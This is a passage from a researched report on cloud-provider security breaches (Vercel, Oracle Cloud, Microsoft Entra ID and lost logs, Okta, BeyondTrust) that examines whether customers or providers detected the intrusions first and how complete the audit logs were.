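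Context.ai wrote in its *Security Update* (2026) that it learned only from Vercel's information and its own further investigation that the intruder had probably also copied tokens for users' outside accounts. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but a Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and given the tool "Allow All" permissions. This put Vercel in much the same position as the customers of Codecov and CircleCI. It saw what someone had done with a stolen token and told Context.ai what had been stolen.

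Vercel has not explained how it first noticed the intrusion. On the day Vercel announced it, a hacker claimed to have the company's internal databases and demanded $2 million. Vercel may have learned of the theft from the hacker, as some Snowflake customers probably did, or it may equally have found the intruder itself. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers, but the only evidence he gave was that they had moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well.

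### The warning of 10 April

After Rauch described the breach on X on 19 April, a customer named Andrey Zagoruiko replied that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key. He said the key had never existed outside Vercel. If that is right, OpenAI's warning was a sign of the theft nine days before Vercel told its customers.

Trend Micro labelled this claim as single-source. PiunikaWeb (2026) also covered it, but relied on the same post and found no official comment. Vercel does not mention the warning in its bulletin, which it last updated on 16 October 2026 to close the incident. There is therefore no independent confirmation that OpenAI sent the warning or that the key had been stored only at Vercel.

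The timing is plausible, since Trend Micro dates the intruder's search through customers' variables to March or April. It is less clear how OpenAI would have found the key, because its system usually raises an alert when a key appears somewhere public, such as GitHub or a text-sharing site, and a thief would normally keep a working key secret.

Zagoruiko may also be right about both the warning and the key but not have detected the breach at Vercel. While investigating, Vercel found a small number of customer accounts that someone had compromised separately, apparently without breaking into Vercel. According to SC Media, Rauch said that attackers had used malware to search people's computers for the keys to such accounts, then quickly listed the variables not marked as sensitive. A thief who got into Zagoruiko's account this way could have taken a key stored only there. Vercel has not said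 whether his account was one of those compromised separately.

Trend Micro nevertheless concluded that leaked-key warnings from companies such as OpenAI, GitHub and Amazon are now a primary early sign of a break-in at a platform. GitHub's warnings to Twilio in 2021 and to Heroku in 2022 support that view much better than Zagoruiko's post does.

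## Oracle Cloud, where customers confirmed a breach the provider denied

Nobody has confirmed Zagoruiko's account of the Vercel breach, but in March 2025 several Oracle customers separately confirmed that the data a hacker was selling about their staff was real. Oracle denied at the time that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud. In April it told customers that a hacker had got into two older servers, which it did not count as part of Oracle Cloud.

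Oracle sells databases and business software, and rents out computers, including to AI developers.

### The sale listing and the denial

On 20 March 2025, a user called "rose87168" offered about six million records for sale on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data. The seller said the records came from Oracle Cloud's login servers. According to the security firm CybelAngel's *Our Investigation of the Oracle Cloud Data Leak* (2025), the account was only two weeks old, and the seller had demanded $20 million. The seller would also trade the data for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software maker doesn't yet know about.

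The records included encrypted passwords, key files and entries from a staff directory. The seller also published a list of 140,621 company domains. Some of these looked like tests and some companies had several, according to a BleepingComputer article that Digitpatrox reposted as *Oracle customers confirm data stolen in alleged cloud breach is valid*, so the list overstates the number of companies involved.

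As proof, the seller pointed to a text file on login.us2.oraclecloud.com, one of Oracle's login servers. The file contained the seller's email address, and only an intruder or a rogue insider could have put it there. Claburn (2025) reported in The Register that the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages, had captured the file on 1 March, almost three weeks before the sale. Someone later had the archived copy removed, though another survived at a slightly different address. Security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Jake Williams alleged that Oracle had requested the removal.

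Oracle responded on 21 March that there had been "no breach of Oracle Cloud", that the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud, and that no Oracle Cloud customers had "experienced a breach or lost any data". Oracle gave the same statement to a reporter the following Monday, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Firms Say Evidence Seems to Confirm Oracle Cloud Hack*.

All three sentences were about Oracle Cloud. Oracle did not explain what the credentials were for, or deny that someone had broken into another of its systems.

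### How customers checked the samples

The seller sent a sample of 10,000 lines to Alon Gal, the chief technology officer of the security firm Hudson Rock. Gal found some of his own firm's customers in it and asked them to check four things, according to Techzine's *Oracle hack*:

1. Did the user accounts exist?
2. Did the tenant IDs match theirs?
3. Did the accounts belong to a production environment (one in real use) or a test environment?
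4. Did the accounts have access to sensitive data?

By 25 March, three customers had confirmed that the data was real, Jones reported in The Register. One said the users in the sample had access to sensitive information. Another said the records came from a production environment but dated from 2023. The third recognised its users and tenant IDs, and said it used them in production.

BleepingComputer obtained more samples from the seller and contacted the companies named in them. Several confirmed that the names, email addresses and other details were correct. SecurityWeek also reported hearing from customers who had found their data in the leak (*Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack*). Outsiders can't check these answers, because BleepingComputer's sources insisted on anonymity and Gal did not name his. Some of the same companies may have spoken to more than one of the three, but Hudson Rock and the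 two news outlets asked separately and got the same answer.

Apart from Oracle, only the customers could check whether the records were real. A security firm could tell that a record was in a plausible format, but not whether the person in it existed and worked where the record said. Customers could check that with just a list of their own users.

But each customer could confirm only its own records. The security firm Kela found 1,547 domains and 1,510 tenant IDs in the sample, spread across 90 countries. The seller's list of companies was longer, so most companies on it had no records to compare and could learn only that they were listed. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, emailed members whose domains were listed, but wrote in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that it could not confirm whether the claims affected Oracle's services.

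### What a match can prove

A match between the sample and a customer's own records shows that the data is real, and the evidence is stronger when outsiders can't easily collect the details. Names and work email addresses are often public or available in older leaks, so a fraudster could assemble a convincing list of them, but tenant IDs are harder to find. The security firm CloudSEK argued that the sample's volume and structure made it extremely difficult to fabricate. This seems right, since a forger would have needed accurate details from more than a thousand organisations.

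A match does not show where the thief got the data, because a company keeps its staff's details in its own directory and may copy them to several outside services, any of which could have leaked them. Records from many unrelated customers in the same format do suggest a shared source, although thieves had stolen the Snowflake data offered for sale in 2024 from each customer separately. The text file showed that the seller could write to an Oracle login server. Together with the matches, it made a break-in at Oracle very likely, even before the company admitted one.

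The match also gives only a rough idea of when the theft happened. A record from 2023 must have been stolen that year or later, but the thief could have copied an old database in 2025.

Customers also cannot tell from matching records how the thief got in. The seller claimed to have used a known flaw in Oracle Access Manager, Oracle's login software, that let an attacker take over the system without a password. Oracle had released a fix in early 2022. An archived page shows that the login server was running a version affected by the flaw on 17 February 2025, but not whether Oracle had installed the fix. If the seller was telling the truth, Oracle had left its own server unprotected for about three years after releasing the fix to customers. CybelAngel's unnamed source instead attributed the breach to a 2020 attack on Java, a widely used programming language.

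### Which servers count as Oracle Cloud

Around the start of April, Oracle staff began telling some customers that an attacker had got into a "legacy environment", according to a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal (2025). The attacker had taken usernames, passkeys and encrypted passwords, but Oracle said these posed little risk because the system had been out of use for eight years. It also said the FBI and CrowdStrike were investigating. Customers told Beaumont they had received these warnings only verbally.

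Oracle began sending written notices on 7 April, 18 days after the sale listing. In one notice, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack*, Oracle wrote that a hacker had accessed and published usernames from "two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI" (Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the company's current cloud). Oracle said that nobody had entered an OCI customer's environment or seen its data, and that the passwords on the two servers were unusable because they were encrypted or hashed.

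In the same notice, Oracle said Oracle Cloud was "also known as" OCI, according to CSO Online's *Oracle admits breach of ‘obsolete servers,’ denies main cloud platform affected*. The March denial could be accurate under that definition even though someone had broken into an older Oracle service. Beaumont believed the servers belonged to Oracle Classic, Oracle's name for its earlier cloud services. He called the distinction "wordplay" because Oracle had sold the earlier services as cloud services and still managed them.

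The distinction between OCI and Oracle's older systems matters to customers that used only OCI. There is no public evidence that the hacker got into OCI, and matching records from an older login server would not show it. Gideon Taylor, an Oracle services provider, relied on the distinction in its *Oracle Cloud Security Incident* notice, in which it told its customers that they were unaffected because the company used only the newer systems. The seller admitted to being unable to crack the passwords, which supports Oracle's claim that they were not immediately usable.

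But the March denial was misleading. The server's address ended in "oraclecloud.com", and CloudSEK (2025) found setup instructions from two other companies, OneLogin and Rainfocus, that described it as a working login server for Oracle customers. Such instructions can stay online long after a service closes, so they are weak evidence that customers still used the server in 2025, but they show why a customer would have thought it was part of Oracle Cloud. If Oracle had said in March that the hacker had reached an older login system, its customers could have started changing passwords more than a week earlier.

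Oracle's claim that the system had been out of use for eight years is also hard to reconcile with the age of the data. A Hudson Rock customer dated its records to late 2023, one of Bloomberg's sources said some credentials were from 2024, and the seller claimed to have data from 2025. CybelAngel's source said Oracle had put the data at about 16 months old, which also points to late 2023. Perhaps customers had stopped using the servers but some automatic process kept copying newer accounts to them.

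The notice probably also understated what the hacker took. Oracle had mentioned only usernames and passwords it described as unusable, but the security firm Trustwave found job titles, phone numbers and home contact details in the data. Max Solonski, the security expert who obtained the notice, argued that usernames alone could count as customer data and warned that someone might crack the passwords. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that can't be directly reversed, but a thief can hash millions of guesses and look for a match. Encrypted passwords can be reversed with the right key, and the seller claimed the stolen files contained the information needed to do it.

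### Who knew first

Oracle eventually admitted that the hacker had broken into its systems. The first public sign was the sale listing. No customer is known to have noticed anything before then, and the theft of a directory from Oracle's server would not have left an entry in a customer's own logs. Customers supplied the evidence that made the seller's claim credible, but they did not have to trace the data to Oracle because the seller had already named it as the source.

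Oracle may well have known about the intrusion before the listing. CybelAngel's source said the intruder was in a login system shared by many customers as early as January 2025, and that Oracle suspected a breach in late February. Oracle reportedly removed the intruder within days, around the time of the first ransom demand in early March.

This account comes from one anonymous source, but the seller also claimed to have contacted Oracle before going public. BleepingComputer saw what appeared to be an email from the seller reporting the hack to Oracle's security address. It also saw a supposed exchange with an Oracle employee using a private email account, but could not verify that the exchange was real or that the person worked for Oracle.

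Oracle's customers publicly confirmed the breach while Oracle was denying it, but if CybelAngel's source is right, they did not detect it before Oracle did. Microsoft and Okta had needed time to work out what had happened, but Oracle would already have known the essentials when it issued its denial, so better logs would have done little to shorten the delay.

### What CISA advised

On 16 April, almost four weeks after the sale listing, CISA (2025) published guidance on a "potential" compromise of an older Oracle cloud. It wrote that the scope and impact "remains unconfirmed", but that customers should act anyway. It told organisations to:

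- reset the passwords of users they knew were affected, especially where a central login system did not manage those passwords
- search their code, scripts and configuration files for embedded passwords and keys, and replace them with credentials from a central store
- watch their login records for unusual activity, particularly by powerful accounts and accounts used by software
- require a second login factor that resists phishing, wherever possible.

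CISA was particularly worried about embedded credentials because they are hard to find and can give a thief access for a long time. That is a good reason to doubt Oracle's argument that old credentials posed little risk, as is the fact that some of the passwords used in the Snowflake thefts still worked after four years. An organisation could follow most of CISA's advice without knowing whether the servers had been part of Oracle Cloud, but it would need to know which of its users were affected.

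### What the lawsuits have established

The lawsuits have added little to the public record of this incident. On 31 March 2025, Michael Toikach of Florida filed a proposed class action in federal court in Texas. He accused Oracle of negligence and of failing to notify victims within the 60 days that Texas law allows, according to Jones. The deadline claim looks premature. If Oracle first suspected a breach in late February, 60 days had not passed when he sued. There appears to be no public ruling on how the hacker got in or what Oracle knew.

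Two larger sets of claims against Oracle concern other breaches. Law360's page on *In re Oracle Corporation Data Breach Litigation* (2025) describes a breach in July 2025, not the breach of the login servers. That breach involved Oracle E-Business Suite, a package of business software, according to *Dartmouth Oracle Data Breach Settlement* (Levine, 2026). Dartmouth College agreed to pay $750,000 to settle claims over the same incident.

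The other breach was at Oracle Health, which runs patient records for hospitals. A filing with the Texas attorney general put the number of people affected at nearly 20 million (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Texas AG Says Oracle Health’s 2025 Breach Affected 20M Individuals*). Oracle told customers that this was a separate intrusion, although it too involved older servers. A lawsuit alleges that Oracle had not yet moved those servers to Oracle Cloud (Becker’s, *Oracle Health sued over alleged data breach affecting US hospitals*).

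There is no official count of the customers who had records on the two login servers. Oracle also has not publicly said how recent those records were or why servers it called obsolete were still connected to the internet.

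## Provider failures that customers' logs would not show

The theft from Oracle's login servers would have left nothing in the customers' own logs. A flaw in Microsoft's systems, discovered in 2025, could also have let an intruder read other customers' directories without leaving a record, and in 2024 a Microsoft software bug destroyed some of the logs that customers use to look for intruders. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited either.

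### The Entra ID flaw, 2025

Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations, keeps each customer's list of users, their permissions and its login rules in a separate tenant. In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema was preparing two conference talks when he found that he could get into almost any customer's tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) traces this to a combination of two weaknesses.

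Microsoft's services use internal tokens, called Actor tokens, to act for a user in another service. An older interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer's tenant they came from. Mollema could therefore use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in another customer's tenant, including a Global Administrator, who can change anything there. He thinks Microsoft's separate government clouds were probably safe from an outsider because they have their own signing keys.

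The mistake resembles the one behind the 2023 State Department breach, in which Microsoft's mail service accepted a token with a valid signature without checking what kind of key had signed it. In 2025, the management interface accepted a genuine token without checking whose it was. Customers could do nothing about either mistake. Actor tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, which customers use to restrict logins by location or device, so no setting would have kept an intruder out.

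The main difference is in what the customer would have seen. CISA found that Storm-0558 could not have avoided leaving entries in the mail log. With the Entra flaw, an intruder could have read a great deal without leaving any. Microsoft did not log the issue of Actor tokens, and any such entry would have appeared in the intruder's tenant anyway. The older interface kept no log of requests that customers could see, although its replacement does. Mollema lists what an intruder could have read without a trace:

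- users' personal details
- groups and administrators' roles
- the tenant's settings and login policies
- applications and their permissions
- details of devices, and the recovery keys for their encrypted disks where the customer had stored these in Entra.

Unlike reading the directory, creating an account or giving an application new permissions would usually have left an entry in the victim's audit log. The directory does not contain emails or files, so an intruder who wanted those would first have had to make a change of this kind. A theft like the one from the State Department would therefore probably have left at least one entry, but the intruder could have used the directory to map the whole organisation without leaving any.

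That entry would have been easy to overlook because it named a real administrator. Its one oddity was that the administrator's login name appeared beside the display name of a Microsoft product, such as Exchange. Few customers would have had any reason to look for this mismatch before Mollema published his findings, along with a search for it that he wrote with two other researchers, Fabian Bader and Olaf Hartong. The search has to ignore changes to groups, because some Microsoft products legitimately make those with Actor tokens. BeyondTrust's method of comparing activity with logins might have worked better, because the administrator would have appeared to make a change without logging in.

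Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August it further restricted who could obtain Actor tokens for the older interface. Microsoft had taken longer to shut out Storm-0558, but this time it had Mollema's full explanation to work from.

Microsoft told customers much less. Its notice of 4 September assigned the flaw the number CVE-2025-55241 and said that it "requires no customer action to resolve". That was true, but SecurityWeek argued that the notice disguised a far greater threat, and The Stack called the notice "bare-bones". Customers learned how serious the flaw had been when Mollema published his account on 17 September.

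Mollema reports that Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is somewhat reassuring, since Microsoft could see requests that its customers could not. But he does not say how far back those records went or how long the flaw had existed, and customers cannot check for themselves. He also criticizes Actor tokens in general. Each one works for 24 hours, and Microsoft can't cancel it in that time. In July 2025 Microsoft described its efforts to remove such practices, but according to Mollema it has not disclosed how many of its services still use the tokens.

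### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

Most customers had never had a log of requests to the older Entra interface. A year before Mollema's discovery, Microsoft lost entries from other logs available to customers.

At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that collect log entries on Microsoft's servers began to malfunction. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's explanation that engineers had changed the logging service to address a limit in it, and that the change could freeze the part of the program that sent entries onward. The program still collected entries and saved them on the server, so restarting it recovered whatever was there. But when its limited storage filled up, it overwrote the oldest entries, which Microsoft cannot recover.

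Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September. By 19 September it had a workaround, which was to restart the programs or the servers they ran on. For some services the gaps lasted until 3 October. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), a post by a cloud security firm, gives these dates:

| Service | What it does | Period affected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Handles logins | 5 September to 3 October |
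| Sentinel | Searches logs for threats and raises alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Collects logs from other services | 5 September to 3 October |
| Healthcare APIs | Exchange medical records | 7 to 20 September |
| Logic Apps | Run automated tasks | 8 to 20 September |
| Trusted Signing | Signs customers' software | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Builds business applications | 9 to 19 September |
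| Virtual Desktop | Runs remote desktops | 14 to 29 September |

The loss of Entra's login records was probably the most serious. Someone who logged in with a stolen password in mid-September might have left no record. Those records also feed Microsoft's security products, including Sentinel, so a customer could also have missed the alert that the login should have triggered. Exchange Online, whose log the State Department had used, was not on the list of affected services. Trusted Signing lost so many log entries that Microsoft undercharged some customers.

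Business Insider first reported that Microsoft had lost customers' log data. According to the customer notice quoted in Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, a bug had affected only the collection of logs and was unrelated to a security breach. Microsoft notified administrators through the Microsoft 365 Message Center and Azure Service Health. The Message Center notice dates from 3 October, four weeks after Microsoft noticed the problem, according to cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024). Some customers may have heard sooner through Azure Service Health.

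John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had contacted every affected customer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft. Both men may have been right, because Microsoft classed its Message Center notice as a data privacy message, which only a Global Administrator or a designated privacy reader could open. The people who searched the logs may never have seen it.

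Customers could have discovered some of these gaps on their own. A simple alert can catch a log that normally receives thousands of entries an hour and suddenly receives none. But most of these logs were missing only some entries, and a 10% drop looks much like a quiet day. Mitiga advised customers to check their own tools for falls in volume, and not to assume that they were unaffected because Microsoft hadn't contacted them. Long-term log storage, which Mitiga sells, would not have helped, because the missing entries had never reached the customer.

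Another gap that year lasted from 19 June to 29 July, when Entra's login records omitted the final results of some logins that used a second factor, according to a Microsoft notice reposted in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024). Microsoft had caused this gap too, by changing a configuration. After the September losses, it promised to monitor the health of its logging programs and improve its testing, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*.

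### Copilot and the missing file names

Logs that arrive on time can also be incomplete. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files on an employee's behalf, and the audit log is supposed to name each file Copilot opens. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log did not record which file Copilot had read.

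An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential documents unnoticed. It could also happen by accident. Korman found it while testing a product that relied on the log, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

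Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August, but that it did not plan to inform customers. It said it had not given the flaw a public reference number because customers did not have to install anything. That is a poor reason for not telling them, because a fix corrects only future entries, and a company that relies on its log in an investigation or a lawsuit needs to know that the log is incomplete. By contrast, Microsoft had sent notices about the lost logs of 2024.

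The fix seems to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test of asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the log listed the files Copilot had used. The flaw was narrower than the one in Entra, because Copilot can open only files the user has permission to read. It hid what an insider, or someone with an insider's token, had read, but did not let anyone into another customer's tenant.

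### Where customers have caught intruders

Whether a customer can find an intruder in its logs depends largely on whether the intruder acts inside the customer's tenant or stays in the underlying systems that only the provider can see. It also depends on whether the provider's logging produced the relevant log, and did so completely.

| | Logging works | Logging fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder acts inside the tenant | The customer's log contains the activity. The State Department, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare caught intruders here. | The customer's log has a gap. Examples are reads through the Entra flaw, logins lost in September 2024 and files opened by Copilot. |
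| Intruder stays beneath the tenant | Only the provider has a record, as when intruders copied files from Okta's support system. | Nobody has a record. Microsoft has no logs that show how it lost its 2016 signing key. |

Every known case in which a customer caught an intruder with a log belongs in the top-left cell of the table. That includes the CircleCI customers who noticed someone using their stolen credentials, although the useful records came from GitHub and Amazon. The Codecov breach does not fit in the table because the customer who exposed it compared a file with its checksum and needed no log.

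In several of these cases, including the State Department's and Okta's, the intruders started in provider systems that customers' logs don't cover. Customers saw them only when the intruders used what they had stolen to enter a tenant. The intruder who copied Oracle's directory already had what he wanted, so he did not need to enter a tenant.

The table can't show how common each kind of intrusion is. People can only report breaches that somebody finds, so an intrusion that left no record would probably be missing from it. Four companies or agencies in one cell could mean that most intruders end up inside tenants, or just that those intruders are the ones who get caught.

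### Logs of the provider's own access

Customers could see part of the bottom row if providers showed them when staff or internal systems accessed their data. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked for this as part of its tenth recommendation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each offer something of the kind, but their approaches differ.

Google's Access Transparency comes closest to a real log. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency*, when Google's staff open a customer's content in a supported service, it records which resource they opened, what they did, why, and any support ticket number. A companion product, Access Approval, lets the customer refuse access. During an outage, engineers can go ahead without approval, though Google Cloud says that supported services still log what they do.

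Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists what the log leaves out:

- access that the law forbids Google to disclose
- access by staff to whom the customer has itself given permission, which goes in the ordinary audit log if the customer has turned that on
- queries that do not target one customer's data, such as the average size of records across many customers
- names and public identifiers of resources, such as storage areas and virtual machines
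- access by Google's standard automated systems.

The last of these probably matters most. Google has a sensible reason for not logging what its automated systems do with customers' data, since they handle it constantly and the log would be enormous. Google also says it verifies that each job runs code that several people have reviewed, and an intruder's own program should fail that check. But if an intruder could get an approved program, such as a backup tool, to copy the data, the customer might see nothing. This is a realistic worry because Okta's intruders got in through an account meant for software.

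Log coverage also varies between products. Google Cloud warns that staff access to customers' data on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, one of its AI services, "isn't always logged".

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox mainly lets customers approve or refuse support engineers' access to their data. When an engineer working on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, needs to see a customer's data, the customer receives a request that expires after four days. The Azure log records the request and whether the customer approved it. In Microsoft 365, which includes email and files, the audit log also records everything the engineer did, according to ASD's *Customer Lockbox*, guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency.

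A customer has to switch Lockbox on, and Microsoft names three situations in which it will not receive a request:

- Microsoft has to act urgently, for instance to restore a service or to investigate a security incident.
- An engineer sees customer data by accident while working on something else, such as a network fault.
- A government or court demands the data.

Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, listed the same exceptions in April. Microsoft says such emergencies are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. The exception for security incidents is reasonable, because Microsoft could not wait four days for an answer while an intruder was at work. But it means a customer may receive no Lockbox request during a break-in at Microsoft, when the customer would most like to know who is looking at its data.

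Amazon relies more on making access impossible. Its Nitro System is the hardware and software beneath the virtual machines that AWS rents out. AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff can maintain the host only through a limited set of logged commands that do not reach customers' data. If the design works as described, it is better than a log because it prevents the theft. But customers get no ongoing evidence that it works, and AWS claims zero operator access for "many" of its core systems, not all.

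AWS describes a permit system for support work in the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. The customer signs a permit with a key that it controls, and the permit limits what support staff may do. CloudTrail, the ordinary AWS audit log, records their actions. More generally, AWS promises not to access customers' data without their agreement, except to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law.

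### Who writes the log

The provider writes all these records. Even an honest provider can lose them through a bug, as Microsoft did with its customers' login records. An intruder with enough control of the provider's systems might be able to stop or alter them. An intruder might also reach customer data without using the tools that create the records. Lockbox sends the customer a request when an engineer wants to see the customer's data, but not when an intruder finds the same data in a memory dump on the corporate network.

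Customers can partly get around this by keeping their encryption keys outside the provider. Google lets customers keep their keys in another company's system, so Google has to send that system a request whenever it needs to decrypt stored data. With Key Access Justifications, each request includes a reason, and the customer has to approve it before Google's staff can decrypt anything. The outside system can keep its own list of requests, which an intruder at Google could not edit. The intruder could still send a false reason, or wait until the customer's own software had decrypted the data and copy it then. Google and other providers sell machines that keep data encrypted in memory to make such copying harder.

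A customer can also test a provider-access log by opening a support case, asking an engineer to open a particular file, and checking whether an entry appears. A missing entry means the log is incomplete, but an entry shows only that the log covers the way the engineer opened the file, which is why 1Password's test of Okta's logs misled it in 2023.

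## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Customers gave the first warning in four of the seven cases in the table below: Codecov, CircleCI, Microsoft and Okta. In all four, most of the other affected customers noticed nothing. The delay runs from the first customer's report until the provider concluded that the problem was on its side, or began to act as though it was. For Oracle, it runs from the sale listing to the first written notices.

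| Case | What the intruder took | First known sign | Who saw it | Delay | Affected customers that saw nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | Secrets from build machines | A checksum that did not match | A customer | None | Apparently all but one |
| CircleCI, 2022 | Stored secrets and tokens | Use of a decoy key | A customer (another made the first known report two days later) | 2 days | Nearly all |
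| Microsoft, 2023 | Email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | An unfamiliar program opening mail | State Department | 10 days | Probably the other 21 organisations |
| Okta, 2023 | Support files of 134 customers | An email about a request nobody had made | 1Password | 17 days | 130 of 134 |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Data of more than 100 customers | A hacker's boast | A security researcher | Not applicable, as nobody found a break-in at Snowflake | Most, perhaps all |
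| Oracle, 2025 | A staff directory and encrypted passwords | A sale listing, unless Oracle already knew | Anyone reading the forum | 18 days | All, before the listing |
| Vercel, 2026 | Customers' stored secrets | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Okta figure combines the 129 customers whose sessions the intruders never used with the one customer whose hijacked session Okta itself had to find. The table leaves out the Entra ID flaw, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it, and the theft of Anodot's tokens, because it is unclear who noticed first.

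### Where the days went

At Okta, almost all the delay came after the first warning. The intruders got in on 28 September, 1Password noticed them the next day, and Okta took another 17 days to find the account they were using. At Codecov, a customer noticed the altered script after 60 days, and the company removed it in less than a day. Microsoft's case falls in between. The State Department reported the campaign about 32 days after it began, and Microsoft discovered that the tokens were forged ten days later.

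Believing customers sooner would have helped a great deal at Okta but not at all at Codecov. Cloudflare might not have been affected at all, since the intruders probably took its file during their last hours in Okta's support system.

The delays depended heavily on the evidence the customer could provide. Codecov's customer reported a fault in Codecov's own file. The State Department and 1Password reported strange activity in their own accounts, which can have many causes, most of them on the customer's side. CircleCI received a similar report, but with GitHub's help it acted within two days.

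### Breaches that the provider found first

To test explanations for the customers' success, it helps to have some cases in which they failed. BeyondTrust, which had spent October 2023 trying to convince Okta of a breach, was itself the provider 14 months later. Its Remote Support service lets a customer's IT staff connect to employees' computers. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) gives the company's account of how the intruders got in:

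1. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon accounts.
2. There they obtained an API key, a secret that lets one program give commands to another.
3. They used the key against a second Amazon account, which ran Remote Support.
4. They reset passwords in the Remote Support areas of 17 customers and went in.

BeyondTrust noticed odd behaviour in one customer's area on 2 December 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By 5 December it had found that several customers were affected and had cancelled the key. This took three days, compared with 17 at Okta.

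The US Treasury was one of the 17. In a letter to the Senate, it wrote that it learned of the theft from BeyondTrust on 8 December, and that the intruders had reached some employees' workstations and unclassified documents (Department of the Treasury, 2024). It attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese state. BeyondTrust said in an advisory, quoted in CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*, that it notified "known impacted customers" on 5 December. Perhaps it had not yet identified the Treasury as one of them.

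A customer may still have played some part in the discovery. According to SecurityWeek, BeyondTrust said it had found the stolen key during "a root cause analysis into a Remote Support SaaS issue", but did not explain who had raised the issue. A customer whose password had stopped working might well have called for help. But there is no direct evidence of this, and the Treasury, at least, did not yet know of the compromise.

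Microsoft also found the group it calls Midnight Blizzard, part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in its corporate email. It detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after the group guessed the password of an old test account. Microsoft said it found the activity by reviewing records of how programs accessed its mailboxes, much as the State Department had done seven months earlier. Microsoft was in effect a customer of its own mail service. Its other customers could not see those mailboxes, even when the stolen emails were ones they had sent to Microsoft.

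In November 2025, OpenAI learned of a breach at Mixpanel from Mixpanel itself. The analytics company, which measured how people used the website for OpenAI's developer products, discovered an intruder on 9 November. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. The data included developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. The intruder had copied it from Mixpanel's systems, so OpenAI's logs would not have recorded the theft. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

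### Skill

1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare all sell security products, and the State Department's own staff wrote the rule that detected its intruders. BeyondTrust's security expertise also helped it trace the attack to Okta within a day.

The customer that exposed the Codecov breach only had to compare a file with a published checksum. 1Password's discovery began when an employee read an automated email and knew it was wrong. A decoy key like the one that alerted a CircleCI customer takes little expertise to set up.

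Security companies are also prominent among the customers that noticed the Okta breach because the intruders chose to attack them. Four of the five customers with hijacked sessions noticed, and three of those four are security companies. Only one customer failed to notice, and it is unnamed, so it is impossible to tell whether less expert companies would have done worse.

Organisations with security expertise also missed intruders. Cloudflare took nine days to notice that people were using its stolen credentials in November 2023. The Treasury told the Senate that its investment in security had given it detailed logs, which it credited with helping its response, but its first warning came from BeyondTrust.

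### Watching a few valuable accounts

The Okta cases support this explanation best. The intruders used administrators' sessions, and companies watch administrators more closely than other staff. Cloudflare's alert on Thanksgiving Day 2023 also came from a change to a group of administrators.

These customers all watched something with a narrow range of normal behaviour. Only certain programs open mail at the State Department, and its rules covered the whole department rather than just a few important mailboxes. Codecov's customer checked a published script, which should match its checksum exactly, rather than an account. Decoy keys also fit, because nobody should ever use one. An administrator's account often has this property too, because few people use it and they can remember what they did.

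This version also helps explain the failures. Analysts use Snowflake to run large searches, so a large search by a thief with a valid password may look ordinary. Support staff use Remote Support to open other people's computers, and the Treasury's intruders used it the same way. But both groups of victims could have watched for unfamiliar locations, so this explanation only partly excuses them.

### Intruders inside the tenant

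The Okta breach comes close to a controlled comparison. The intruders entered the tenants of five customers, four of whom noticed. They also accessed files belonging to 129 other customers, who had almost nothing to notice and reported nothing. Mixpanel's and Oracle's customers were in the same position as those 129.

A customer has a chance to detect an intruder inside its own tenant but may still miss it. Intruders read the Commerce Department's mail for 17 days before Microsoft warned the department. Thieves entered the tenants of more than 100 Snowflake customers, and few if any detected them without help.

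The intruder has to leave a trace where the customer can find it, but that can be outside a tenant at the breached provider. Codecov's customer found the trace in a downloaded file, and CircleCI's customers found it in their accounts at other companies. In most of these cases, the intruder left the trace by entering a tenant somewhere.

### Providers that suspect the customer first

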